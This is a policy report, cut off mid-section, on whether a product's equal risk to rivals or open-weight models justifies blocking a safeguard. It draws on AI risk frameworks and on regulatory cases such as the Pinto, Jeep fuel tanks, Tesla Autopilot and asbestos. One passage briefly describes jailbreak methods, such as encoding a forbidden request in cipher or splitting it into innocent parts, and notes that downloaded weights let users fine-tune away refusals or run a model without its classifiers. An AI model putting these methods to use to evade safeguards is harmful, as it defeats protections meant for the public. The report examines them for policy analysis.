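# Whether equal risk from rival or open-weight models should block an AI safeguard

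## What does it mean to argue that a product is no riskier than its rivals?

The equal-risk argument is that a safety restriction on a product should not apply because people can easily get rival products that are just as dangerous or worse. People make this argument against restrictions imposed by governments and against those a maker is considering for its own product. Car makers, chemical producers and exporters have all used it. AI developers now do too, and the rival may be a competitor's chatbot or a model that anyone can download and run.

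Here, a *safeguard* is any measure that limits a product's harm, whether the product's maker adopts it or a government imposes it. A *substitute* is another product a user could use for the same purpose. *Displacement* is the share of blocked or deterred users who switch to a substitute.

### From the premise to a conclusion

The argument starts from the premise that available rivals are at least as hazardous as this product, and concludes that a safeguard on this product is unjustified. The premise alone does not establish that conclusion. Suppose two garden ponds on one street are equally deep and unfenced, and one owner puts up a fence. The other pond is as dangerous as before, so the premise is true, but the street is safer because a toddler stopped by the fence does not go looking for the other pond.

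Closing the gap requires a further premise, and the premise needed depends on the conclusion. People draw at least four different conclusions, sometimes several at once.

The most common version of the argument is that the safeguard will do no good because users will switch. A barman may refuse to serve a drunk customer, for example, only for the customer to get the same whisky in the next pub. The argument assumes that nearly everyone the safeguard stops will reach the substitute and do as much harm with it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, breaks this assumption into conditions for AI misuse. People who mean harm must know that the rival model can help them, switching must take little computing power or effort, and having both models must give them nothing that one alone would not. According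 to the brief, attackers probably would not always know of the rival or be able to switch easily, and a second model is unlikely to add nothing, since models with different strengths can do more together. These are judgements rather than measurements, and they concern only deliberate misuse. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice by accident harms whoever is using it, so total harm grows with the number of people exposed, whatever the rival does.

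Some go further and say that the safeguard will cause harm. For example, if a town closes a lake that has a lifeguard, some swimmers may go to a flooded quarry in the next heatwave. Equal risk is not enough to support this conclusion, because the substitute has to be more dangerous, and by enough to outweigh the harm avoided among people who stay at home. If half the swimmers stay at home, the quarry must be more than twice as dangerous as the lake for the closure to increase deaths.

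The complaint of unfairness hardly depends on what users do. If a police officer pulls over one driver from a line of speeding cars, the driver may be right that the others were speeding too and still have no claim to avoid a ticket. To have that claim, the driver needs a moral or legal premise that like cases must be treated alike, and a second premise that the remedy is to let this driver go rather than stop the others. An officer who can stop only one car at a time has a reasonable answer to both.

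Another argument is that society has already accepted the risk. For example, a ski resort might defend a new run by pointing out that it is no steeper than runs people ski every day. This assumes that people have weighed the danger of the existing runs and found it tolerable, rather than never noticing it or having no power to change it. Even if they have accepted that danger, that is different from accepting the additional broken legs that would result if the new run attracted more skiers.

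Evidence for one of these conclusions may be irrelevant to another. For example, a finding that only half of users switch would refute the claim that a safeguard is useless, but it would not affect the complaint of unfairness.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

People who make this argument about AI usually use terms from risk management. *Absolute risk* is the total risk a product poses, without subtracting the risk other products already cause. *Marginal risk* is the risk a product adds to a stated *baseline*, the situation it is compared with.

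Suppose that 100,000 households buy a new portable gas heater, and that it kills 20 people a year. Without it, the same households would have bought older heaters, which would have killed 19. The new heater's absolute risk is 20 deaths a year, and its marginal risk against today's market is 1. If the baseline is instead a world without gas heaters, where these households would wear warmer clothes, the marginal risk is 20. The figure of 1 also assumes that every household would have bought another heater. If half would have gone without, the older heaters would have killed 9.5 people a year on average, and the marginal risk would be 10.5. A low marginal risk against rivals therefore depends on an assumption about how many people would otherwise have used a rival, which is easy to miss when someone quotes only the result.

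Marginal risk should also be stated as a number of cases rather than a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks already kill so many more people.

Developers have sensible reasons to work with marginal risk. Williams and colleagues explain that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good data on an AI model's absolute risk, but one can often compare two models without it. And if a new model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, it adds little risk. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written at the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, but add that most evaluations still don't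 make the comparison systematically.

The problem is the choice of baseline. A developer can compare its model with a person working without AI, the technology of some earlier year, its own previous model or a competitor's. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts these options into a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. According to the paper, developers' policies are inconsistent about which they mean. The equal-risk argument always uses a post-AI baseline, which changes as new models are released. In the heater example, suppose each year's heater replaces the last and kills one more person than the last did. Every launch then has a marginal risk of 1, but after ten launches the toll has risen from 20 to 30. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises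 the same concern about successive AI releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it bad policy to judge each open release by the one before.

A fixed baseline would stop the drift, but it attributes to the tenth maker harm that the other nine would have caused anyway, so it is a poor guide to what the tenth maker's safeguard would achieve. The moving baseline is better for estimating that, though it is close to useless for judging whether the total has become too high.

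One developer's marginal risk also depends on how many developers there are. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* puts the number at the frontier between three and ten, depending on how one counts, so one developer's share should naively still be a tenth to a third of the total risk. That is a fair point about risks that add up, like accidents, but it applies less to an attacker who needs only one model and can choose among ten.

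### Open-weight and closed models

The model behind a chatbot consists largely of *weights*, numbers set during training that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, run it and modify it. Users can reach a *closed model* only through the developer's service or an authorised host. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 among the open-weight models, and Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 among the closed ones. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term is imprecise because most of their developers publish the weights without the training data and code.

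A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release. Hosting sites can take the files down, which deters casual users, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. A closed rival may get a better filter next week, and the claim of equal risk may then no longer be true. An open-weight rival stays as dangerous as it was on the day of its release, or becomes more dangerous as people modify it.

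It also limits which safeguards a developer can use. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, sorts safeguards by how they work: limits on what a model knows, training that shapes how it responds, automatic detection, control of access, and help for outside defenders. The table adds two kinds that matter here, security for the model's files and the decision to delay or withdraw the model. Its last column draws largely on Tse and colleagues.

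| Safeguard | What the developer does | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes hazardous material before training, so the model never learns it | Lasts, though users can feed the missing information back in |
| Trained refusals | Trains the model to decline dangerous requests | Users can undo it with a little further training |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Runs separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and blocks or reroutes dangerous ones | Users can run the model without them |
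| Access limits | Checks who users are, or admits them in stages | Work only before publication |
| Security for the weights | Guards the files against theft | Has no purpose left |
| Delay or withdrawal | Holds a model back, or switches it off later | Delay works until publication; withdrawal cannot recall the copies |
| Help for defenders | Shares warnings, tools and findings with governments and others | Continues |

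Data filtering seems to withstand hostile retraining best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which it was ten times more effective than defences that developers add after training. But filtering also removes useful knowledge, because much of the biology and computer security that could help attackers also helps vaccine makers and network defenders.

Closed models keep all of these safeguards, but any of them can fail. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as putting a forbidden request in cipher or breaking it into innocent-looking parts. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request, while a narrow one works only in particular circumstances. When someone says that two closed models are equally risky, it therefore matters whether they mean the models in ordinary use, after a jailbreak, or with the safeguards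 off, because the comparison can give quite different results in each case.

### Which safeguard, and who is speaking

Someone can use the argument against one safeguard without opposing others. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to the forced withdrawal of its model Claude Fable 5, arguing that the capability at issue was "widely available from other models". It also defended its own filters, which it said had reduced Fable's risk to the level of existing models. These positions are consistent, but if a product is as safe as its rivals only because of a filter, its maker cannot cite that equality as a reason to remove the filter.

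Withdrawal also removes more than filtering does, because it takes away every use of a model, while a filter takes away the dangerous uses and, by mistake, some harmless ones. A modest reduction in harm may therefore justify a filter but be far too small to justify withdrawal. Conversely, a developer might reasonably say that it is pointless to block chemistry questions that every rival answers, and still agree to withdraw the model if it turns out to do something no rival can.

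The argument's purpose also depends on who makes it. A regulated firm uses it to get relief from the rules. The firm knows its own product much better than its rivals' products, and it has money at stake in the comparison. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

A rival may have the opposite interest in the same facts. If its product is restricted, it gains by showing that a competitor's is equally dangerous, since the restriction might then cover both. A rival with an unrestricted product gains by denying that the two are equally dangerous.

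If a regulator can enforce a rule against a rival product, equal risk is as good a reason to extend the rule to that product as to drop the rule. Regulators often can, but they may not be able to when the rival is in another country or is an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied.

A developer deciding about its own safeguards both makes the argument and judges it, and it has no power over the rival. OpenAI was in this position before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and with a version of OpenAI's own closed model o3 that complied with harmful requests. They gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model would add to existing technology, because the company could do little about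 an open-weight model once it was out. That comparison informed a single release, but several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have written rivals' behaviour into their standing policies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says that if developers also count the models they expect from competitors, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

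## How have other industries used the argument, and when did it succeed?

Some of the best-documented cases come from American road safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can press a manufacturer to recall a vehicle if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and it publishes its reasons when it closes an investigation or refuses to open one. Every car carries some risk, so the agency often judges whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing the vehicle with similar ones, which it calls peers. A manufacturer whose car does no worse than its peers has a good chance of avoiding a recall, so the result depends heavily on which vehicles count as peers and what the agency measures.

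### The Suzuki Samurai

The Samurai was a small, inexpensive four-wheel-drive vehicle. In July 1988, *Consumer Reports* advised readers not to buy it because it rolled over too easily. Two safety groups petitioned NHTSA that year to investigate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety Agency Won’t Probe Suzuki Samurai Overturnings*, the agency had reports of 113 rollovers, with 120 injuries and 25 deaths.

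NHTSA turned down the petitions. It mostly blamed the drivers, many of whom were young and inexperienced, and found evidence of alcohol in half of the accidents. It compared the Samurai with other vehicles most clearly eight years later, when it rejected another petition. In its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (1996), NHTSA wrote that the Samurai's rollover rate was no worse than that of most other light utility vehicles, although it was significantly higher than that of most passenger vehicles.

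So the Samurai looked normal compared with other small off-road vehicles but dangerous compared with ordinary cars. The comparison with cars might have justified a rule for the whole class. But NHTSA had refused in 1987 to write a stability standard, partly because a vehicle's stability alone predicted rollovers poorly, and partly because the law might not allow a standard that eliminated a whole class of vehicles. The agency would not single out the Samurai, because its rivals were similar, and it would not act against the whole class. It agreed in 1988 to consider a rollover standard, but it did not require electronic stability control, which prevents many rollovers, on all new light vehicles until the 2012 model year.

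NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP97-006* (1999), which concerns the Ford Bronco II, lists the agency's earlier rollover cases on the Jeep CJ, the Samurai, the Bronco II, and the Isuzu Trooper and its twin, the Acura SLX. NHTSA closed them all without finding a defect. When it first investigated the Bronco II, it found a rollover rate similar to those of several other vehicles, including the Jeep CJ, the Samurai and the Trooper. The comparison was not very reassuring, because it used vehicles that had drawn rollover complaints as evidence that the others were normal.

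The ranking also changed with the data. In Michigan's records for 1986 to 1990, 29% of the Samurai's single-vehicle crashes began with a rollover, compared with 39–49% for versions of the Bronco II and 49–51% for the Jeep CJ-5. In a national sample for 1988 to 1996, the Bronco II's rate was significantly lower than the Samurai's, though the sample contained few Samurais. Another weakness is that the measure divides rollovers by single-vehicle crashes, so if poor handling doubles both, the rate doesn't change.

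Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, compared the vehicles on a test track instead. In a statement carried by The Auto Channel (1997), it reported that only four of the 57 sport utility vehicles, minivans and compact trucks it had tested since 1988 showed a significant problem, and the Samurai was one of them. NHTSA objected to this kind of evidence because, when it tried the group's test on the Trooper and the SLX, the results were not repeatable and depended on the driver. After the agency accounted for this, both vehicles performed much like a comparable vehicle.

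Suzuki's success with the regulator did not help it much with buyers. It sold 77,493 Samurais in the model year of the bad review and 1,435 in the next, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996).

### The Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, had its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. Ford recalled the 1971–76 models in 1978 under pressure from NHTSA, even though the cars had met the federal fuel-system standard in force when Ford built them.

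The best version of the equal-risk argument came 13 years later, in the law professor Gary Schwartz's *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Schwartz compared the Pinto's deaths from all kinds of crash with those of other small cars, in a table that the blog Automobile and American Life (2016) reproduces. In 1975 the Pinto's rate was 298 deaths per million cars, compared with 274 for the AMC Gremlin, 288 for the Chevrolet Vega, 333 for the Toyota Corolla and 378 for the Volkswagen Beetle. By this measure the Pinto was an ordinary small car of its time. Schwartz also put deaths from Pinto rear-end fires at 27, far below the hundreds that critics had alleged. Defenders of the car still cite the article. A Ford manager used it to correct a WardsAuto columnist who had brought up exploding Pintos while writing about Toyota.

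The overall death rate is a poor measure of the fuel tank's safety, though. Suppose a typical small car has 300 deaths per million cars a year, and rear-end fires cause 2 of them. A car with a tank five times as dangerous would have 8 more deaths, or 308. That difference is smaller than the gap between the Pinto and the Vega, so a terrible tank could be hard to detect in the overall rate. Schwartz was aware of this. The Pinto's share of deaths in rear-end crashes with fire was well above its share of the cars on the road.

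Schwartz's table is therefore good evidence against the common claim that the Pinto was exceptionally deadly. But it gives a regulator little reason not to require a fix to the tank, because an owner who keeps the Pinto is safer with a better-protected tank, however dangerous Beetles are.

### The Jeeps with rear fuel tanks

Chrysler fought a similar case over a similar fuel tank position, and this time both sides argued in detail about the comparison with peer vehicles. In June 2013 NHTSA asked the company to recall about 2.7 million Jeeps: Grand Cherokees from model years 1993 to 2004 and Libertys from 2002 to 2007. The agency's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2014), reports 90 fires and fuel leaks after collisions involving these models and the related Cherokee, with 75 deaths. NHTSA compared the Jeeps with compact and medium sport utility vehicles built in the same years and found that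 they did worse.

Chrysler refused NHTSA's recall request the next day. Its *White Paper on NHTSA's Recall Request* (2013) makes both of the comparisons that mattered for the Pinto. The company described the Jeeps as among the safest vehicles of their era across all crashes. It also calculated rates of fatal rear-impact crashes with fire per million years of vehicle operation, and found 24 models with a higher rate than the Liberty and 54 with a higher rate than the Grand Cherokee. NHTSA had recalled none of them. Chrysler complained that the agency had left out many models with rear-mounted tanks and worse records.

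Chrysler's longer list mixed cars with sport utility vehicles, and the models with higher rates than the Liberty included the Toyota MR2, the Mazda RX-7 and the Chevrolet Corvette, all sports cars. The Center for Auto Safety's *White Paper on Concerns With Chrysler Recall of the Jeep Grand Cherokee* (2013) pointed out that an MR2 weighs about 2,300 pounds and a Grand Cherokee about 4,100, so people in the MR2 are more likely to die from the impact itself. Chrysler's measure counted any fatal rear-end crash with a fire, even if the fire killed nobody.

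The Center, the advocacy group that had asked for the investigation, reviewed federal records for 1992 to 2011 and counted only crashes in which fire did the most harm. It found 21 for the two Jeeps and none for eleven of the models Chrysler had offered as comparisons. Only the 1994–2004 Ford Mustang had a similar rate. The raw counts need some caution because the Jeeps were far more common than some of the other models. Rates for rare models are also unreliable. The Honda Passport appeared on one of Chrysler's charts because of a single crash, which the Center found was a head-on collision.

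Advocates could also choose a convenient rival. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to NHTSA Administrator David Strickland* compared the Jeep Grand Cherokee only with its biggest competitor, the Ford Explorer. It put the Jeep's risk of a rear-impact crash in which fire caused a death at more than 20 times the Explorer's. The letter also converted Chrysler's reassuring rate of one death per million years of operation into five deaths a year if five million Jeeps are on the road.

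The two sides disagreed about which vehicles were peers partly because they were asking different questions. Comparing the Jeeps only with other vehicles that have rear tanks can show whether Chrysler built a bad example of a common design, but not whether the design is dangerous. Comparing the old Jeeps with their successors better isolates the effect of the tank's position. Insurance Journal's *Chrysler’s Recall Refusal of 2.7M Jeeps Could Invite Major Liability* (2013) reported that Chrysler moved the tank ahead of the axle on the Grand Cherokee in 2005 and on the Liberty in 2007. The Center could find no rear-impact fires in the redesigned vehicles. This evidence is only suggestive, because those vehicles had spent fewer years on the road, but old and new Jeeps differ in far fewer other ways than a Jeep and a Corvette do.

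The Center also rejected the idea that a worse rival would excuse Chrysler. It quoted Lynn Bradford, a former head of enforcement at NHTSA, who compared the agency to a traffic cop and said "we pull over one offender at a time."

Chrysler and the government settled two weeks after the refusal. Chrysler (2013) still denied that the vehicles were defective, called them "among the safest in the peer group," and argued that the damage in most of the severe crashes "would have occurred in vehicles of other makes and models." But it agreed to a voluntary recall of the 1993–98 Grand Cherokee and the 2002–07 Liberty, about 1.56 million of which were still in use. Dealers would fit a trailer hitch to vehicles that lacked one, so that its steel structure would help protect the tank in low-speed impacts. For 1999–2004 Grand Cherokees, Chrysler offered only to inspect other companies' hitches and replace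 them if necessary.

Critics objected to the deal. Safety Research & Strategies' *Burning Questions* suggested that NHTSA had accepted a token remedy because the design was too hard or costly to fix. It also noted that François Castaing, a retired Chrysler engineer, had testified that the towing package did not protect the tank. NHTSA took the unusual step of running its own crash tests. In reconstructions of a 35 mph collision, a Grand Cherokee's tank leaked in two of three tests without a hitch and in neither of two tests with one. In a 40 mph collision, a Liberty leaked badly without a hitch and did not leak with one. Eight tests, counting one on a removable towing bar, are not many, but they gave the agency some reason to think that the hitch worked in moderate crashes.

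The equal-risk argument helped Chrysler only where the evidence supported it. NHTSA accepted that other vehicles did about as badly in the most severe crashes, and it did not demand a remedy for those crashes. It dropped the 1999–2004 Grand Cherokee because the risk was smaller than in the recalled models, and the Cherokee because the data did not show an unreasonable risk compared with peers. At low and moderate speeds, where the recalled Jeeps had done worse than their peers, NHTSA accepted a repair that it expected to make them about as safe as those peers. The agency therefore also used the peers' record to decide how much improvement to require.

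### Tesla Autopilot

In the Tesla case, the comparison with rivals counted against the manufacturer. Autopilot steers the car and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Several other companies sell similar systems. NHTSA began looking at Autopilot after Teslas struck vehicles at emergency scenes, and eventually reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) excludes about half of them, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Across the investigation, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which misuse of the system seemed to have played a part.

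Comparing companies by crash counts alone would have been unfair. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Teslas can report crashes automatically over the mobile network, while most rivals wait for customers to file a claim. Tesla might look worse because it learns of more crashes. But it mostly receives data when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021. The agency concluded that better reporting did not fully explain the difference between Tesla and other companies, and it did not rely on the crash counts.

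NHTSA looked instead at how the crashes happened and how the systems worked. It could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for paying attention but still had not been watching the road properly. NHTSA then asked other manufacturers about their systems and tested some of those systems. When a driver turned the wheel, rival systems paused lane-keeping and then resumed it, while Autopilot resisted the driver and then switched its steering off. Rivals also tended to choose names containing words like "assist", which remind drivers that they are still in charge.

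NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because Autopilot was easy to switch on and did a lot of the driving, but had weak checks on the driver's attention. This comparison with rivals is stronger evidence of a defect than a difference in crash rates would have been, because it links the way people were crashing to a feature that rivals handled differently. It does not show how much more dangerous Autopilot was per mile than rival systems.

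In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles to strengthen the warnings to drivers. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that nearly 99% of them had received the remedy by January 2026, but not whether the remedy worked. NHTSA had opened a second case to find that out in April 2024, when it closed the first. In a letter to Tesla, it noted that one of the changes was off by default on cars already on the road, and that drivers could turn it on and off, even while driving.

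NHTSA has since investigated other Tesla features. In March 2026 it moved its investigation of Full Self-Driving, a more capable system, to the stage that usually comes before a recall. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the agency had linked nine crashes to the system, and that Tesla's update for poor visibility might have prevented only three of them. A month later the agency closed a separate inquiry into a feature for moving the car remotely, after Tesla had updated the software. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency did so because the incidents were infrequent and low in severity. That is a judgement about absolute risk, so it would hold regardless of how rival features performed.

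### Neonicotinoid insecticides

Pesticide makers used a version of the argument based on what farmers would switch to. Farmers often apply neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides, as a coating on seeds. The growing plant absorbs them, so traces reach the pollen and nectar that bees collect. In 2013 the European Union restricted three of them on crops that attract bees, and in 2018 it banned all outdoor use of the same three. Manufacturers and farming groups warned that growers would go back to older insecticides, especially pyrethroids, which they spray on the crop, and that the environment would be no better off. The European Commission went ahead because the EU's food safety authority had found risks to bees.

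The warning was partly right. Kathage and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of restrictions on neonicotinoid and fipronil insecticides on pest management in maize, oilseed rape and sunflower in eight European Union regions*, surveyed farmers about the first season after the restrictions. In five of the eight regional cases, farmers treated the soil or sprayed the crop more, mainly with pyrethroids. In four cases they planted untreated seed because no other insecticide coating was available, and in three they switched to seed coated with a pyrethroid or a neonicotinoid that was still legal. Some sowed more densely or checked for pests more often. Many thought protecting the crop now took more time and money. Scott and Bilsborrow (2019), in *The impact of the EU neonicotinoid seed-dressing ban on oilseed rape production in England*, also found that growers were spraying more.

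So farmers did a good deal of switching, but the surveys did not measure the effect on bees. The substitutes also posed a different hazard. English farmers spray young oilseed rape against flea beetles in autumn, months before the crop flowers, whereas a seed coating can leave traces in the flowers. Autumn spraying can still harm other insects, including some that eat pests. Evidence of more spraying therefore shows that farmers did not simply go without insecticides, but it does not show that the restriction did more harm than good. Showing that would require comparing the damage from each treatment as farmers actually used it.

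### YouTube and Australia's age limit

The argument can also make a safeguard broader. In November 2024 Australia passed a law requiring social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The government planned to exempt YouTube, largely for its educational value. Meta, Snap and TikTok objected, and TikTok compared the plan to a ban on selling soft drinks to minors that exempted Coca-Cola. The companies argued that YouTube had much the same features as their own services, including short videos and automated recommendations, and exposed children to the same kinds of content.

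These companies had a commercial interest in the outcome and had criticised the law, but their comparison was as good a reason to include YouTube as to exempt them too. In June 2025 Julie Inman Grant, the country's online safety regulator, advised the government to drop YouTube's exemption. In her office's research, 37% of the children who had seen harmful content online named YouTube, more than named any other platform. YouTube's share is large partly because so many children use it, so the figure does not prove that an hour on YouTube is riskier than an hour on TikTok. But for a government that wants to reduce total harm, a service's share of that harm matters as well as the risk per hour.

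YouTube replied that it was a video-sharing platform, not social media, which was again an argument about the comparison group. The government was not persuaded, and in July 2025 it announced that the law would cover YouTube. The age limit took effect on 10 December that year. Children can still watch videos without an account, which preserves some of the educational value that had been the reason for the exemption.

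### What decided the outcomes

These cases suggest a fairly simple test for choosing a comparison group, which is whether the product's users would have considered the other product instead. NHTSA's sport utility vehicles meet this test better than Chrysler's sports cars, because few families shopping for a Grand Cherokee would otherwise have bought a two-seat Toyota. The pesticide makers named the right substitutes, even if they proved less about the damage than they needed to. When every product in the group shares the suspected flaw, the comparison is useful mainly for finding out whether the manufacturer followed common practice. That may matter for blame, but a regulator cannot learn from it whether the practice is safe.

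Whether to use the overall rate or the rate for one defect depends on the remedy. If a regulator wants to take a car off the road, its overall safety matters, because its owners will switch to another car and face all of the replacement's dangers. If the regulator wants a repair, the owners keep the same car, so the useful comparison is between the car with and without the repair. A good overall record could have been a reason not to scrap every Pinto, but it was a weak reason to leave the fuel tank unrepaired.

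Regulators rarely gave the cost of the remedy as their reason, so its influence is harder to prove, but it seems to fit the American cases. It is easier to accept that a product is no worse than its rivals, and do nothing more, when nobody has a cheap way to improve it. The Samurai's stability depended on its width and height, so a recall had no obvious part to replace. By contrast, adding a trailer hitch was a much smaller job than moving the fuel tank on more than a million old Jeeps, and Tesla could change its warnings with software.

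Much also depended on what the regulator could do about the rivals. NHTSA had no rollover standard to apply to the Samurai and its peers, and it doubted that the law would let it write one strict enough to remove a whole class of vehicles, so Suzuki's rivals were a reason to leave the Samurai alone. Australia's government had not yet brought its age limit into force, so it could still drop a planned exemption for YouTube, and it did so because YouTube resembled its rivals.

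## When must regulators by law consider the risks of rival products?

NHTSA compares a vehicle with its peers because it finds the comparison useful, and it has a lot of freedom in choosing those peers. In some other fields, a regulator that ignores rival products can lose in court or before a trade tribunal, while in others it can safely ignore them. The rules differ mainly in who must produce the evidence and in what a successful challenger gets, which is not always the removal of the safeguard.

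### Asbestos and its substitutes

In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned nearly all asbestos products in stages, under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Asbestos fibres cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases. The agency had worked on the rule for ten years and expected it to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in the future, at a cost of $450–800 million. Manufacturers challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991) gave two main reasons for striking most of it down.

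One was that the law required the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. EPA could choose from measures ranging from warning labels to a complete ban, and the court expected it to start with the mildest and show why each fell short. EPA had instead compared a ban only with the existing rules, which may have overstated the ban's benefits. For example, the industry claimed that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure from brakes by as much as 90%. If that was right, and deaths fell in proportion, a ban would have saved only about 10 more lives than the controls, rather than the 102 that EPA counted.

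The other reason was that EPA had refused to assess the materials that would replace asbestos, some of which also cause cancer. The agency argued that asbestos was a serious, well-understood danger and that it should not have to measure the risk of every replacement before acting. Smith replied that "a death is a death", whichever material causes it.

A challenger first had to produce credible evidence that the likely replacements were toxic or worked less well as safety equipment. The court then required EPA to compare the harms and formally find that its ban was still reasonable. EPA did not have to find and test every possible substitute, and it could disregard weak evidence that a company had submitted just to slow it down.

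Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives EPA expected to save. The court had few worries about substitutes in new cars, because nearly all of them already came with asbestos-free disc brakes. Older cars were a problem because engineers had designed their brakes around asbestos. A researcher who helped write a study commissioned by EPA warned that skidding accidents could outweigh the health benefits of replacing asbestos. EPA answered that NHTSA would soon regulate the new brakes, but the court pointed out that regulation would not solve the problem if it was technical, as it might be.

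The equal-risk argument was strongest for water pipes. EPA expected the ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives over 13 years, at a cost of $128–227 million. The likely replacements were PVC, a plastic made from a chemical that causes cancer, and ductile iron. EPA conceded that making either might carry a cancer risk similar to that of making asbestos pipe. A town that needs a water main will buy some kind of pipe, so other pipe would replace nearly all the asbestos pipe, and the ban would save nobody if the replacements were equally dangerous.

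The court's arithmetic was less convincing, though. The court compared the few lives the pipe ban would save with an estimate of up to 20 deaths a year from PVC plants. That estimate covered the plants' existing risk, but the relevant figure was the number of extra deaths from making more PVC to replace asbestos pipe. EPA could also have made PVC safer, since strict controls might have cut the 20 deaths to one and the agency was already considering tighter rules.

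The court sent the rule back to EPA, which could have gathered the missing evidence and tried again but didn't, so most asbestos products stayed legal. The ban survived only for new uses and for products that had left the American market by July 1989. EPA did not complete another ban of an existing chemical under the same provision before Congress rewrote it in 2016.

### What Congress changed in 2016

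Under the U.S. Code, EPA now assesses a chemical's risk separately from choosing a remedy. It first decides whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk in the ways people use it, without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk. Showing that a rival's chemical is just as risky does little to help a manufacturer at this stage, because EPA is assessing the manufacturer's chemical on its own. If the risk is unreasonable, EPA must restrict the chemical until it no longer poses that risk, and Congress has removed the requirement that the restrictions be the "least burdensome" ones.

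EPA considers substitutes when it chooses the restriction. If the agency plans to end or nearly end a particular use, it must consider "to the extent practicable" whether feasible alternatives that are better for health or the environment will be available in time. It may also grant a temporary exemption if a use is critical and has no feasible safer alternative, or if the chemical has a substantial safety benefit over the alternatives. Congress addressed problems like that of the old brakes separately, by requiring EPA to exempt replacement parts for complex products designed before a rule, unless the parts contribute significantly to the risk.

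A manufacturer with evidence that a substitute is dangerous is therefore more likely to get extra time or an exemption than to defeat a rule completely. EPA must still consider how users will respond, but Congress did not require it to prove in every case that the replacement is safer.

EPA used the new law in March 2024 to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported. One was in chlorine production, where some plants used asbestos to separate chemicals. The alternatives use more PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals that EPA also regulates. The agency considered this and kept the ban, but gave chlorine plants at least five years to convert, and some up to twelve.

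Chemical companies challenged the asbestos rule as too strict, while unions and health groups challenged it as too weak. The Trump administration at first planned to reconsider it, which could have taken two and a half years. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025) reported that EPA dropped the plan in July 2025 and would look into issuing guidance instead. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, explained that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule harmed them or their members in a way that allowed them to sue. The rule therefore remains in force, but the court did not decide whether EPA had followed the law in writing it.

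Other bans look less secure. Two months earlier, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the same court struck down the agency's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. According to the National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026), the court held that EPA must judge each use of a chemical separately and must account for workers' protective equipment when there is good evidence that they wear it. The court also found that EPA had not properly considered feasible alternatives to banning the solvent's uses. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride* quotes the court as saying that the law does not authorise "anything like a precautionary or lowest possible risk principle."

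This brings back some of the burden EPA faced in 1991, even though Congress removed the words that burden partly rested on. The decision binds later panels of the Fifth Circuit but not other appeals courts. The panel that dismissed the asbestos challenges declined to discuss what the decision would mean for other rules.

### Australia's salmon ban

Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a government can choose how much risk to accept, and a foreign exporter cannot object just because the choice is strict. But the exporter's government may be able to challenge the choice as inconsistent if the importing country accepts a similar risk from another product.

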